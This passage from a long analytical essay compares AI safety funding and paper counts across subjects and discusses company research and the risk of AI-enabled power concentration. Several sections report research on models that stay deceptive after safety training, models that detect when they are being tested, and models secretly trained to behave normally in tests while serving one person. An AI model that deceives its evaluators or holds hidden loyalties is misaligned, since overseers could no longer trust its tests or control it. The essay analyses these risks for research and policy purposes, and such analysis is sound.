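| No single safety subject | $83.6 million | 10.9% |

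Field-building means paying for what a research field needs to grow, such as fellowships, training programs and new institutes. The count of papers has no equivalent category. Interpretability has the largest share of papers but almost none of the grant money.

Governments supplied about $339 million, or 44% of the total, most of it since 2023. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and funds research on them, supplied $159 million of this, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency supplied $74 million. Philanthropic funders supplied 54% of the total. The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies support through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, supplied 1%.

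The compilation's shares are unreliable for several reasons. About a third of the money is in budgets that the British, Canadian and Australian governments announced, some spread over four or five years. The governments may not have spent all of it yet, whereas most of the philanthropic entries are grants to a named recipient. The compiler acknowledges this and also warns that public dollars, private grants and program budgets are not the same kind of money.

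The compiler also had to assign each very large sum to a single category. The UK institute started with £100 million, or about $125 million at the exchange rate the compiler used, and the compiler counted this as field-building. But the institute spends much of its effort testing models. If the £100 million were counted as evaluations instead, that category would rise to about $222 million and overtake field-building, which would fall to about $201 million.

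The Canadian entry has the opposite problem. The compiler put the Canadian AI Safety Institute's entire five-year budget, about $36.5 million, under evaluations, where it makes up more than a third of the total, but the institute also pays for other subjects. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes four projects that the institute's research program funded at $165,000 each for one year. They are part of the Alignment Project, an international funding coalition led by the UK institute. One project uses game theory to look for guarantees about how groups of AI agents will behave. Another studies whether further training can reliably correct a model that has become deceptive, and a third uses simulated physics data to study how models learn. Only the fourth, on estimating the probability of very rare failures, is close to evaluation. The Canadian Institute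 for Advanced Research, which runs the program, has also set up research networks on fake evidence in court and on linguistic inequality, which would probably count as ethics under Silva's definitions.

A single grantee can be just as hard to classify. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the nonprofit research group FAR.AI received commitments of more than $30 million in 2025 from funders that include charities, a think tank and the AI Safety Fund. It plans to double its staff of 15 researchers, who work on subjects including robustness and deception, and to fund a new governance team, workshops, and fellowships for more than 20 people a year. Any single subject label would not fit much of that money.

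### What the funders report

The compilation is also missing a great deal of money. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder in the field. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The total for those two years, $519 million, is nearly three times the $177 million that the compilation lists from this funder for its entire history.

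If the $519 million replaced the $177 million and nothing else changed, the government share of AI safety funding would fall from 44% to about 31%. Including the funder's grants from before 2024 and from 2026 would lower it further. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion to the same portfolio this year. It committed $352 million in August alone, nearly half of what the compilation lists for all funders over two decades.

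Coefficient Giving is also putting a larger share of its money into AI safety. Its commitments to this AI portfolio more than doubled in 2025, while its total giving across all causes grew by over 50%. But the published totals combine technical safety, security and field-building, so they don't show how much went to interpretability or any other single subject.

A tally of AI safety work can miss work on a danger because another field pays for it. Silva found only one conference paper mainly about biorisk, but Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026. Vaccines and early detection of outbreaks would help against an engineered pathogen whether or not its makers had used AI, so counting only AI safety papers would make the world's effort against this danger look far smaller than it is.

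For most other funders, the public figures are estimates. The numbers in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which tracks the main funders, are often best guesses from public information, and they count some money twice because funders give to one another. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, made no AI safety grants in 2025 but may give about $250 million in 2026. Its work on what it calls "AI resilience" covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of models and the effects of AI on young people. Those subjects range from catastrophic misuse to harms that are already happening, so even an exact total would be of little use for comparing them.

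Larger databases don't yet solve the problem of sorting by subject. Trace, a database run by the charitable funding platform Manifund, tracks about $2.8 billion of AI safety funding and more than 4,500 grants, which makes it far more complete than a list of 79 entries. But Manifund cautions that AI does most of the tagging by cause and may get it wrong, and that some totals for funders that don't report their donations are guesses.

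### The strange figure for interpretability

Only $1.04 million of the $763.6 million in the compilation went to interpretability. The compiler estimated how many preprints each subject's grants would produce at the field's average number of preprints per dollar. Interpretability had about 37 times as many preprints as this estimate. It is far more likely that the calculation omits most of the subject's funding than that its researchers are 37 times as productive as everyone else.

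Grant figures leave out some spending on interpretability research because companies pay for the work themselves. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both do this research, and Google DeepMind has released a large set of interpretability tools.

Goodfire, an interpretability startup, raised $50 million from investors in a single round. The compiler recorded that round separately from grants, along with about $218 million for four other safety companies, because investors expect a return and charities don't. This separation is reasonable for studying philanthropy but poor for measuring effort. Adding only Goodfire's round to the grants would raise interpretability from 0.1% of the total to about 6%.

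Charitable grants for interpretability are also larger than the compilation's figures. In 2023, Manifund gave the initial funding of $143,000 to Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure forms inside neural networks as they learn. Timaeus has since merged with Resolution and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, that funder's largest AI safety grant so far. The merged organization may use the money for many other things, but if it spent even a tenth on interpretability, that would be 15 times what the compilation lists for the whole subject.

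Smaller programs also fund interpretability research. *Funding*, a directory of AI safety funders updated in March 2026, lists a pilot program at Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt. The program offers $300,000 to $1 million for interpretability research on detecting and reducing deception in language models. A single $1 million award would nearly double the compilation's total of $1.04 million. That total is therefore best read as the amount one person could trace to grants labeled as interpretability, not as a sign that the subject is poorly funded.

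### Why money and papers disagree

Even with perfect grant records, ranking the subjects by funding would probably give a different order from ranking them by number of papers. Field-building money often pays to train people who then write papers on interpretability or red-teaming, so the resulting papers appear years later and count toward other subjects. Evaluations can require expensive staff and secure facilities, and a government institute may give its findings to a company or a minister without publishing them.

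Another reason is that the funders in these records don't pay for most of the papers. For the separate count of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS papers, the researchers searched about 2,300 safety papers for links to organizations and funders that specialize in AI safety, and confirmed a link for only about 600. Among papers from 2026, the share was about one in six. The true share is higher, because the search covered only a fixed list of organizations and could miss acknowledgments late in a paper. Even so, much of the growth in safety papers seems to come from university researchers whose funding is unconnected to these grants. A foundation that doubled its spending on a neglected subject might therefore hardly change the mix of conference papers.

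Comparing funding with paper counts is most useful for governance. In the compilation, governance funding rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, when technical safety received $24.6 million. Governance got more than two-fifths of the two areas' combined funding in 2023. A 2019 grant gave $55 million over five years to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. That is equal to about 7% of the compilation's total. The center mainly produces reports for policymakers, which a count of machine learning papers would miss.

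These sums have the same weaknesses as the rest of the compilation, and the 2023 figures leave out field-building and most government money. They also don't show how much of the work concerned power concentration. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that governance is only about 1% of the effort to make AI safe. The panel fears power concentration while the field seems to ignore governance, but this contrast results partly from counting only one kind of output.

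Papers are still a better measure than grants for comparing technical subjects. In two counts, about a third of safety papers were about interpretability, although both counts used similar methods. The grant shares have no comparable support, and they can change greatly when someone moves a single budget to another category.

### Safety spending inside AI companies

All of these figures leave out the money that AI companies spend on the safety of their own models, which may well be the largest budget. Industry appears in the grant compilation almost only through the AI Safety Fund's $9.2 million, which companies and their partners gave to outside researchers. That sum doesn't measure how many people the companies employ on alignment or red-teaming, or how much computing time they use.

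As of 2026, the leading companies don't seem to have published a breakdown of this spending by subject. The best-known figure is from July 2023, when OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power over four years to a new team called Superalignment, which was to develop ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the figure would have covered only the computing for one program, not its cost in dollars or the company's other safety work.

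Papers by company employees give some idea of what the companies work on, but a company can withhold work that would expose a weakness or help a competitor. It may also never write a paper about work that mainly protects a product, such as filtering dangerous requests.

The missing company budgets could change how the effort divides by subject. If companies spend heavily on tests for weapons and cyberattack capabilities, the 11 conference papers on dangerous-capability evaluations greatly understate that work. If most of the money goes to making chatbots follow instructions and refuse offensive requests, alignment training's share of the effort is even larger than its 18.2% share of papers. Companies have less reason to pay for research on whether they are becoming too powerful, so including their budgets would probably make power concentration look more neglected. Nobody outside the companies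 can check this without a breakdown of their spending.

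## The view that catastrophic risks get too little published research

The fear that people will lose control of very capable AI systems and the fear that someone will use one to kill on a large scale have done much to make AI safety a public cause. Yet of the 2,182 conference papers that Silva classed as safety research, only 28 were mainly about the four subjects closest to those fears: scheming and deception (14), dangerous-capability evaluations (11), control of untrusted models (two) and biorisk (one). Silva calls catastrophic risks "almost absent" from the field's peer-reviewed work.

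The shortage matters because the leading AI companies have published policies that promise extra safeguards once a model crosses a danger threshold, and they can act on a threshold only if tests show when a model has crossed it. Silva notes that most of these thresholds concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, or loss of control. Eleven papers in six years is very little research on such tests. Weapons and cyberattacks also drew the most votes of any risk from the Delphi panel, which strengthens the case.

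Silva's paper is mainly about harm to Black people and was not intended as a call for more research on catastrophes. Silva uses the figure of 28 to show that the field pays little attention even to the dangers it calls most serious. Others, who have looked at what AI companies publish, argue for more research on particular catastrophic risks.

### What three companies published up to mid-2024

The companies that build the most advanced models are well placed to study how those models could cause a catastrophe. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) examined what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Their report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is titled *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. It covers technical research on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents,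 and it counts misalignment as a type of accident.

The researchers went through the companies' websites by hand. They also searched a preprint server for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. In total, they found 80 relevant papers. They drew up 11 categories from existing research agendas and expert advice, then put each paper in the one that fit best.

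| Category | What it covers | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Training models on people's judgments, including where people struggle to judge | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Turning a model's inner workings into concepts people understand | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Preventing failures on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Testing for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | 11% |
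| Power-seeking tendencies | Measuring and reducing a model's drive to gain power | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | Making models report what they believe | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Building systems that are safe for theoretical reasons | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Deliberately flawed models built for study | 1 | 1% |
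| Multi-agent safety | Risks from several AI systems interacting | 0 | 0% |
| Control | Limiting the harm a misaligned model can do | 0 | 0% |

Human feedback and interpretability accounted for 50 of the 80 papers. The numbers at the bottom of the table are less reliable because one or two missed papers would change them substantially. An error in the researchers' code excluded some relevant papers from an earlier version of the study. Even the corrected search missed Google DeepMind's work on Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between AI agents, so the zero for multi-agent safety is too low.

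### Why companies favor some subjects

Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company stands to gain from each kind of research. They considered its reputation, the regulations it faces and the usefulness of its products. They did this partly to account for work that companies do but never publish.

In the best-known method of training AI with human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. Researchers first developed this as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more helpful. It reduces offensive replies that could embarrass the company, and advice that regulators might prohibit, such as how to commit a crime. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on methods like this, which already work, and to do less on speculative methods that might need years of research.

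A company has much less to gain from building model organisms of misalignment. News that it has deliberately made a deceptive model could alarm the public or lead to new regulation. If the research shows that the company knew its products might be unsafe, a court may be more likely to find it negligent after an accident. And because these models are simpler than the company's best ones, the company learns little from them about how to improve its products.

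Research on power-seeking can conflict with a product's value. An AI agent that manages a supply chain has to make long plans and keep pursuing them, tendencies that also worry safety researchers. Control research doesn't have that drawback, but Delaney and colleagues knew of no regulation that called for it. They also suggested that a company might not want to publicize a technique that assumes its own models could work against it.

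This analysis is plausible, but it rests on the researchers' reasoning about incentives, not on evidence of how the companies chose their projects. It deliberately leaves out the values of staff and leaders, although all three companies were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Values may matter a lot for interpretability. Anthropic wrote most of the papers on it (12 of 17 according to the study's text, although its table lists 19), and Delaney and colleagues say this may reflect the company's history more than any general incentive.

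Company incentives also can't explain the conference papers, many of which come from universities. The study suggests that interpretability is popular at universities because researchers can improve its techniques without the largest models, which universities often can't access, and because the results are easy to turn into papers. Universities and companies may therefore both favor interpretability, but for different reasons.

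### What had changed by late 2025

The 2024 study is now mainly of historical interest, because several of its nearly empty categories have since grown. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers the year to November 30, 2025, and links to about 800 papers, posts and other items. The reviewers sorted these into research agendas and, for many agendas, estimated the number of people working on them.

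| Research agenda | Outputs listed | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 22 | 5–50 |
| Tests for scheming | 7 | 30–60 |
| Tests for deception | 13 | 30–80 |
| General capability tests | 34 | 100+ |
| Tests related to weapons of mass destruction | 6 | 10–50 |
| Reverse engineering (interpretability) | 33 | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding (interpretability) | 44 | 50–100 |
| Attacks on current models | 57 | 100+ |

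These figures are rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, and they say they are not specialists in most of the subjects. Their lists include blog posts as well as papers, and the same item can appear under several agendas, so adding the rows together could count it more than once. The review also leaves out most work on misuse, so its six outputs on weapons tests don't measure how much misuse research exists.

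Control research changed the most. In September 2024, Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper explicitly presented as control research. Arb Research lists 22 outputs from roughly the following year and names Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the organizations involved. Delaney and colleagues had predicted that companies would take up this work if outside researchers showed it was promising, which seems to be roughly what happened.

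Their prediction about model organisms was too pessimistic. They expected reputational risk to keep this subject unattractive to companies, though they thought Anthropic might continue with it. By late 2025, OpenAI had also published research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave much more widely. Arb Research lists 17 outputs on this subject. Anthropic and OpenAI had also run a joint alignment evaluation and published their findings.

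Even so, most of the staff were still working on subjects that improve products. Arb Research loosely estimates that more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting models until their outputs are acceptable. That is at least ten times its estimate for control. It also estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of the five large AI companies it compares.

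### Subjects that are too new for conferences

The conference count may be low partly because control research has grown only recently. Peer review usually takes months, and Silva's count stops at the 2025 conferences because several of the 2026 proceedings weren't yet available. Much of the control research that Arb Research lists came out too late to be included. For control, this delay probably explains most of the difference between 22 outputs in one year and two conference papers in six years.

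Delay explains less about the other subjects. Even if all 28 papers on the four subjects had appeared in 2025, they would have made up only 2.2% of the 1,282 safety papers Silva counted that year. Biorisk research also had more time than control research to reach conferences. By 2024, researchers had published a test of models' dangerous biological knowledge, early enough for follow-up papers to appear at the 2025 conferences.

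Neither Silva nor Arb Research measured how long papers take to reach conferences, so the 2026 proceedings will provide a better test. The separate count that runs to mid-2026 includes more dangerous-capability papers, and this delay may be part of the reason.

### Tests that appear in company and government reports

For dangerous-capability evaluations, a better explanation is that the results appear elsewhere. Companies often release a model with a system card, a document that describes the model and the tests run on it. Arb Research notes that OpenAI's system cards run to 60 pages and now contain much of the company's public safety work. Silva's count leaves out such company reports, as well as reports from government testers such as the UK AI Security Institute.

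The companies' own papers support this explanation. Safety evaluations made up 11% of the papers in the 2024 study, while dangerous-capability evaluations made up 0.5% of the conference papers. The comparison isn't exact, because Delaney and colleagues also counted tests of whether a model tends to cause harm, and they included only research relevant to large-scale risks. But Arb Research also estimated that more than 100 people work on capability tests, so the 11 papers are unlikely to represent most of the effort.

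But these reports can't fully replace published research. A company that writes its own tests has a reason to make them easy to pass. Delaney and colleagues compare paying outside testers to paying auditors, and warn that companies might prefer the least strict testers. They therefore recommend that governments and charities support research on evaluations no matter how much companies do themselves.

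It is also unclear whether the tests work. Arb Research lists criticisms of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, including "underelicitation", the complaint that testers don't bring out everything a model can do. It also cites research suggesting that models can often detect when they are being tested, which could make the results misleading. Answering questions like these requires research that outsiders can check and repeat. The low count is a poor measure of how much testing takes place, but it may well reflect a real shortage of independent research on whether the tests can be trusted.

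### Biological findings that stay private

Some researchers may also withhold findings on purpose. A detailed study of how AI could help someone make a biological weapon might help an attacker, so a responsible researcher could share it only with a government or the company that made the model. If this is common, a count of published papers will understate the work on biorisk, even if every paper is sorted correctly.

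Delaney and colleagues support this argument in general terms. They point out that publishing safety research can help people misuse AI, give competitors an advantage or raise national security concerns. They add that some researchers may not want to write a paper. But their main example is research on making models resistant to attack, and they offer no evidence about how often anyone withholds biological findings.

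Researchers do publish some work on weapons tests. Arb Research lists six outputs, including a set of virology questions and a paper reporting that language models outperformed experts on difficult biology tests. Six outputs for an estimated 10 to 50 staff is a similar rate to that of reverse engineering, which has 33 outputs for 100 to 200 people. Reverse engineering researchers have little reason to hide their results, so the small number of outputs on weapons tests is not a clear sign of secrecy. The staff estimates are in any case too rough to show how much work is secret.

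Silva's rule of one main subject per paper may explain why only one paper is counted under biorisk. A paper that tests a model's knowledge of viruses could count as a dangerous-capability evaluation. One about removing that knowledge would probably count as alignment training, because Silva's list has no separate subject for unlearning and puts alignment training in a group called "Capability Control & Unlearning". Arb Research lists 18 outputs on unlearning, which is meant to remove knowledge of virology among other things, and others on removing dangerous material from training data.

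The single paper is therefore poor evidence that researchers neglect biorisk, especially since biosecurity funders pay for other defenses against the same danger. But possible secret work isn't good evidence that the effort is large enough either, because readers can't tell from published papers how large any private program is.

### Research that doesn't name the danger

A paper can also help prevent a catastrophe without mentioning one. This could apply to a large part of the field, because interpretability and alignment training together account for 1,159 of the papers Silva studied. A new interpretability tool could help researchers find a model's hidden goal even if its inventors tested it only on arithmetic. Silva found that 37% of safety papers don't describe any harm in their abstracts, so sorting papers by subject could easily miss their value for preventing misalignment.

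Some interpretability research is clearly about this danger. Delaney and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers found features inside a language model corresponding to concepts such as deception and power-seeking. The researchers could change the model's behavior by strengthening or weakening features, but acknowledged that the method was still far from clearly improving safety. Arb Research lists 11 research outputs on detecting lies and deception, several of which involve examining the model's internals. In Silva's count, work like this could fall under interpretability rather than deception.

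The rest of interpretability research is much less certain to help. Arb Research cites several critics who doubt that these methods will reliably detect a deceptive model. Sparse coding, which tries to split a model's internal activity into separate, recognizable concepts, has the most outputs of any interpretability agenda in the review. But in 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a leading form of sparse coding did poorly on practical tasks, and gave it lower priority. The team's researchers now argue for using simpler tools on specific safety problems, but Arb Research lists only three outputs for that approach. And because Silva's rules favor interpretability, some of the 761 papers may have little to do with misalignment.

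Alignment training has a more direct effect, since it makes models behave better in the situations that developers train and test them on, which should reduce many kinds of misalignment. It protects less well against scheming, because a model that hides its aims could behave well in training and act on them later. Delaney and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to be deceptive and then applied standard safety training. The models generally remained deceptive. Safety training can therefore fail to remove deception, but because the researchers created the deception themselves, the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces schemers.

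Research on scheming therefore still looks scarce, even after allowing for work that reaches conferences late or never names the danger. The shortage is probably smaller than the count of 14 papers out of 2,182 suggests, because Arb Research estimates that 30 to 60 people work on tests for scheming, not far below its estimate for sparse coding. But it lists only seven outputs from the scheming work, compared with 44 from sparse coding. Outside researchers therefore have much less to examine on scheming, the danger that general alignment training is least likely to fix.

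## The view that power concentration and other structural risks get too little

Some researchers think that power concentration and other structural risks rival misalignment, and that far too few people work on them. Better tests for scheming would help people keep control of AI systems but wouldn't determine which people have that control. Even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, a president could use AI to cancel an election, and companies could replace workers until ordinary citizens had little bargaining power.

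People who hold this view describe several dangers. A small group might seize power, people might gradually lose influence, or competition might push everyone to drop safeguards. Classified by source, the first is misuse because it is deliberate, while the other two are structural. In all three cases, making AI obey its owners doesn't remove the danger and sometimes makes it worse.

### How a small group could seize power

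Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups*, a report from the research group Forethought, that AI could remove an old limit on rulers, which is their need for other people's cooperation. Even dictators today rely on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse an order or carry it out slowly.

The report is about future AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. The simplest danger is that a leader replaces people with AI systems loyal only to that leader. For example, a military might train its autonomous weapons to obey the head of state rather than the law. Once there were enough of these weapons, the head of state could order a coup without persuading any generals.

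The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might train a model that behaves normally in tests but serves him when it matters. If that model then helps build later models, it could pass the loyalty on, until governments and armies are using systems loyal to him. Or officials might keep the most capable system for themselves and use its advice and inventions to gain enough power to take over.

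In *Extreme power concentration*, a guide for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Hadshar (2025) adds that a country or company with a large lead in hacking could disable other people's military AI or turn it against them. She notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize a country, because they persuaded other forces to stay out. But she also says that mature democracies almost never have coups, and that controlling one government is still far from controlling the world.

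In one experiment, deceptive models generally stayed deceptive after safety training, which gives some support to the idea that AI systems could have secret loyalties. A coup would require much more, including armed forces that deploy autonomous weapons widely and inspect them badly. The case for this danger is mostly an argument about what future systems would allow, and nobody has data on how likely a coup would be.

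Davidson and colleagues propose that AI companies audit their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several outside parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would make it harder for secret loyalties in one company's models to spread through a whole state.

### How people could lose influence without a coup

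*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that could arise without a conspiracy. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to function, which gives those who run them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this need is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

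In the economy, the process starts with ordinary competition, as companies that have people check every decision lose business to those that let faster, cheaper AI decide. As more companies hand decisions to AI, less money goes to wages. Workers' pay is currently about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending is about 70%, so a collapse in wages would also reduce people's power as customers. Businesses would then have less reason to make what people want.

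The early signs might be reassuring, since wages in a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues rise at first and collapse only when few tasks are left to automate. Even then, governments might support everyone generously, so people could be richer than today but have little say over where resources go. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until some couldn't afford necessities.

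The same thing could happen to the state. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers became more responsive because they needed their subjects' taxes and military service. A government that collected its taxes from AI companies and defended itself with machines would need neither. A post on the online forum LessWrong, also called *Extreme power concentration* and written by a member of the research group EuroSafeAI, compares such a government to countries that live on oil revenue, which "usually don't have a great political track record". The comparison is useful because researchers can study these countries, though they still need people to serve in their armies and ministries.

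Kulveit and colleagues argue that an ideology that ruined the communities that believed in it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that create and spread ideas could keep such an ideology going even if it only harmed people.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these problems make one another worse, which makes them harder to stop by, for example, passing laws to protect jobs. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on influencing politicians and public opinion, which makes such laws less likely and the companies richer still. They conclude that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

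*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this kind of scenario, which it says assumes that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That assumption may be wrong, because mass unemployment could bring down governments or deprive AI companies of paying customers, and voters might restrict AI while they still could. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist AI to lose to those who don't. This seems right for a single company and perhaps for a small country, but less certain if many governments act together. Kulveit and colleagues also call for research on how to estimate the degree of disempowerment. Until someone can do that, it will be hard to tell whether the process has begun.

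### How competition could erode safeguards

Developers in a race may test their models less than they would like, since a company that takes longer can lose customers to one that doesn't. Alignment methods don't solve this problem, because the hurry comes from the companies rather than their models. Hadshar adds that rivalry between great powers could push armies to deploy autonomous weapons before the weapons are properly protected against tampering.

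Hadshar acknowledges that a monopoly would end the race between AI developers, giving the one that remained less reason to skimp on safety. She also grants that fewer people could misuse dangerous capabilities if only one actor had them. But she argues that the struggle to become that single actor could make everyone more reckless, and that regulation and international agreements could reduce the same risks without a monopoly. She leaves open whether concentrated power would increase or reduce other AI risks overall.

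The trade-off matters for deciding what to fund because a project can reduce one structural risk and increase another, which makes "more work on structural risk" a rather imprecise request. For example, giving more companies access to the most advanced AI would make a takeover by one of them less likely, but it might speed up the race.

### What leaders in the field want more of

People who work on extreme risks seem to want more effort on power concentration. The organizers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed attendees in February, before the event. They published results for the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers.

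One question was "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median answer was 25% and the mean 34.1%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. The median isn't an estimate of how likely power concentration is, because the question didn't separate takeover by AI from takeover by people using AI, and respondents understood "disempowerment" differently. One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they believed might not make the future bad.

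Survey respondents also said whether the community working on existential risks should, "on the current margin", direct more or fewer resources to various risks and fields. Answers ran from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more").

| Category | Mean score | Pattern of answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state | +0.78 | 43 of 59 (73%) said "more" or "much more" |
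| Better futures | +0.51 | Support for more, on balance |
| Misaligned AI takeover | −0.14 | Split by how soon respondents expected highly capable AI |

Respondents were considerably split over misalignment. They gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AI that could do more than 90% of jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Those who answered 2032 or earlier leaned toward more resources for misalignment, while those who gave later dates leaned substantially toward fewer.

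An attendee could consider misalignment the greatest threat and still answer "less" because many people already work on it. One respondent reported answering mainly according to which issues seemed most neglected. Another wanted the community to put less effort into AI-enabled bioterrorism because, in their view, national security agencies would probably deal with it, whereas the threat of an authoritarian state was more likely to come from those agencies.

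In a separate question, 58 respondents chose up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical AI safety research came tenth out of 14, with 15% choosing it. These respondents mostly wanted political and institutional work, so funders could follow their advice without adding many papers to the conferences that Silva counted.

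### Whether the summit steered its own survey

A critic who commented on the published results objected that the summit had partly produced the consensus it reported, because the organizers had invited people who broadly shared one outlook. Prominent members of that group had written memos calling for more work on AI-enabled takeover by humans. The organizers featured those memos on the reading list, then polled the attendees and presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another commenter placed the critic among researchers who study the social and political side of AI safety, so the objection didn't come from someone who dismisses structural risks.

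The organizer who replied conceded that the agenda included talks on AI-enabled takeover by humans, that some of the most popular memos made the same case, and that some people took the survey after reading them. But soon after the memo platform opened, the organizers began ranking memos by attendees' votes. Memos about the dangers of aligned AI did very well, while some that the organizers had featured from the start got fewer votes. The organizer also thought that many attendees had probably taken the survey before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, but didn't have complete data to confirm it.

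The votes are weak evidence, because people would also vote this way if the memos had persuaded them or if they had been invited for their views. Comparing people who answered before the memos appeared with people who answered afterward would be a better test, because it would let the organizers estimate the effect of the reading list. It still wouldn't correct for how guests were chosen, which seems the more serious problem. Other commenters noted that the event drew on a few schools of thought more than others, and that people who worry mainly about present harms would be unlikely to attend.

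The critic also pointed out that the allocation question was ambiguous. Some respondents may have assumed a growing budget and voted for more of nearly everything, while others may have assumed a fixed budget, where more for one risk meant less for another. A mixture of the two could produce a score of −0.14.

The survey is decent evidence that one influential group wants to shift its own efforts, but poor evidence of what AI experts in general want. Worry about power concentration is more widespread, since the Delphi panel ranked power centralization second among its top concerns, though it didn't say where money should go.

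### How many people work on it

Very few people work on power concentration, according to very rough estimates. In her April 2025 guide, updated that December, Hadshar says she is aware of "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" who work on the extreme, AI-driven kind, and even fewer who do so full time. The LessWrong post puts the number of full-time workers at perhaps a dozen and lists Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI as the main groups.

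For comparison, 80,000 Hours' *How to make a difference* estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and only tens on each of many other risks. If these figures are accurate, between one and four people work on power concentration for every hundred on alignment and control.

Neither low estimate comes with a counting method. Each seems to be a tally of the people its author knows about. That approach is easier in a field this small, but it would miss, for example, a law professor who works on the subject and has never heard of Forethought. Both authors also want to attract people to the subject, so they have some reason to stress how few work on it. The two figures are reasonably consistent if most of Hadshar's few dozen people work on the problem part-time.

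The number is low in large part because of the definition. Hadshar doesn't count the many people in governments, courts, universities and civil society who, she says, work against more moderate concentrations of power. Her figure would leave out a competition lawyer investigating an AI company, for example.

The funding figures are even less complete. As of September 2025, Hadshar knew of only one public grant program on power concentration, worth $4 million, though she said more funding was available privately. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to AI safety, security and field-building that year, nearly 90 times as much. This comparison may overstate the gap, because some of that money could have gone to work on power concentration under another heading.

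Funding has also grown since then. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, offered grants of typically $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months. Two grants at the top of that range would total $6 million, more than the whole earlier program. *New RFP on extreme power concentration*, a post by a Longview program officer, lists twelve priority areas, including secret loyalties, mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and the economics of a changed world.

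In a comment on Hadshar's forum post about her guide, *New 80k problem profile*, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving said the risk was at least as great as that of AI takeover and hoped about ten times as many people would be usefully working on it by 2027. No later count shows whether the number is growing at that rate.

### Whether other fields already cover it

Political scientists and economists have long studied power, which is one reason to doubt the shortage. The LessWrong post itself takes its main framework from the sociologist Michael Mann, who divided power into ideological, economic, military and political kinds. It also cites research on why coups succeed and how governments prevent them. Kulveit and colleagues build on economists' research into what happens to wages when machines replace workers. If all of this work counts as effort, the estimate of a few dozen people is far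 too low.

The usual answer is that the older theories assume a coup needs many people's cooperation, which AI might change. Political scientists often model a coup as a coordination problem, in which each officer joins only if he expects the others to. Someone with a force of machines that obey only them would not have this problem. The LessWrong post argues that the older research is still useful if people apply rulers' methods of protecting themselves to protecting democracy. Rulers have learned to make sure that no single commander can act alone, and a democracy could similarly require several people to authorize any major action by military AI.

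The objection is strongest for gradual disempowerment, because established fields already study wages, taxes and political bargaining. It is much weaker for secret loyalties in AI models, because studying past coups would not teach anyone how to find a secret loyalty in a model. Hadshar also reports finding surprisingly little analysis of how AI could damage people's ability to understand what is happening and organize against it. She allows that she may have missed some existing work, which is easy to do when counting research across so many fields.

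### Whether more research would help

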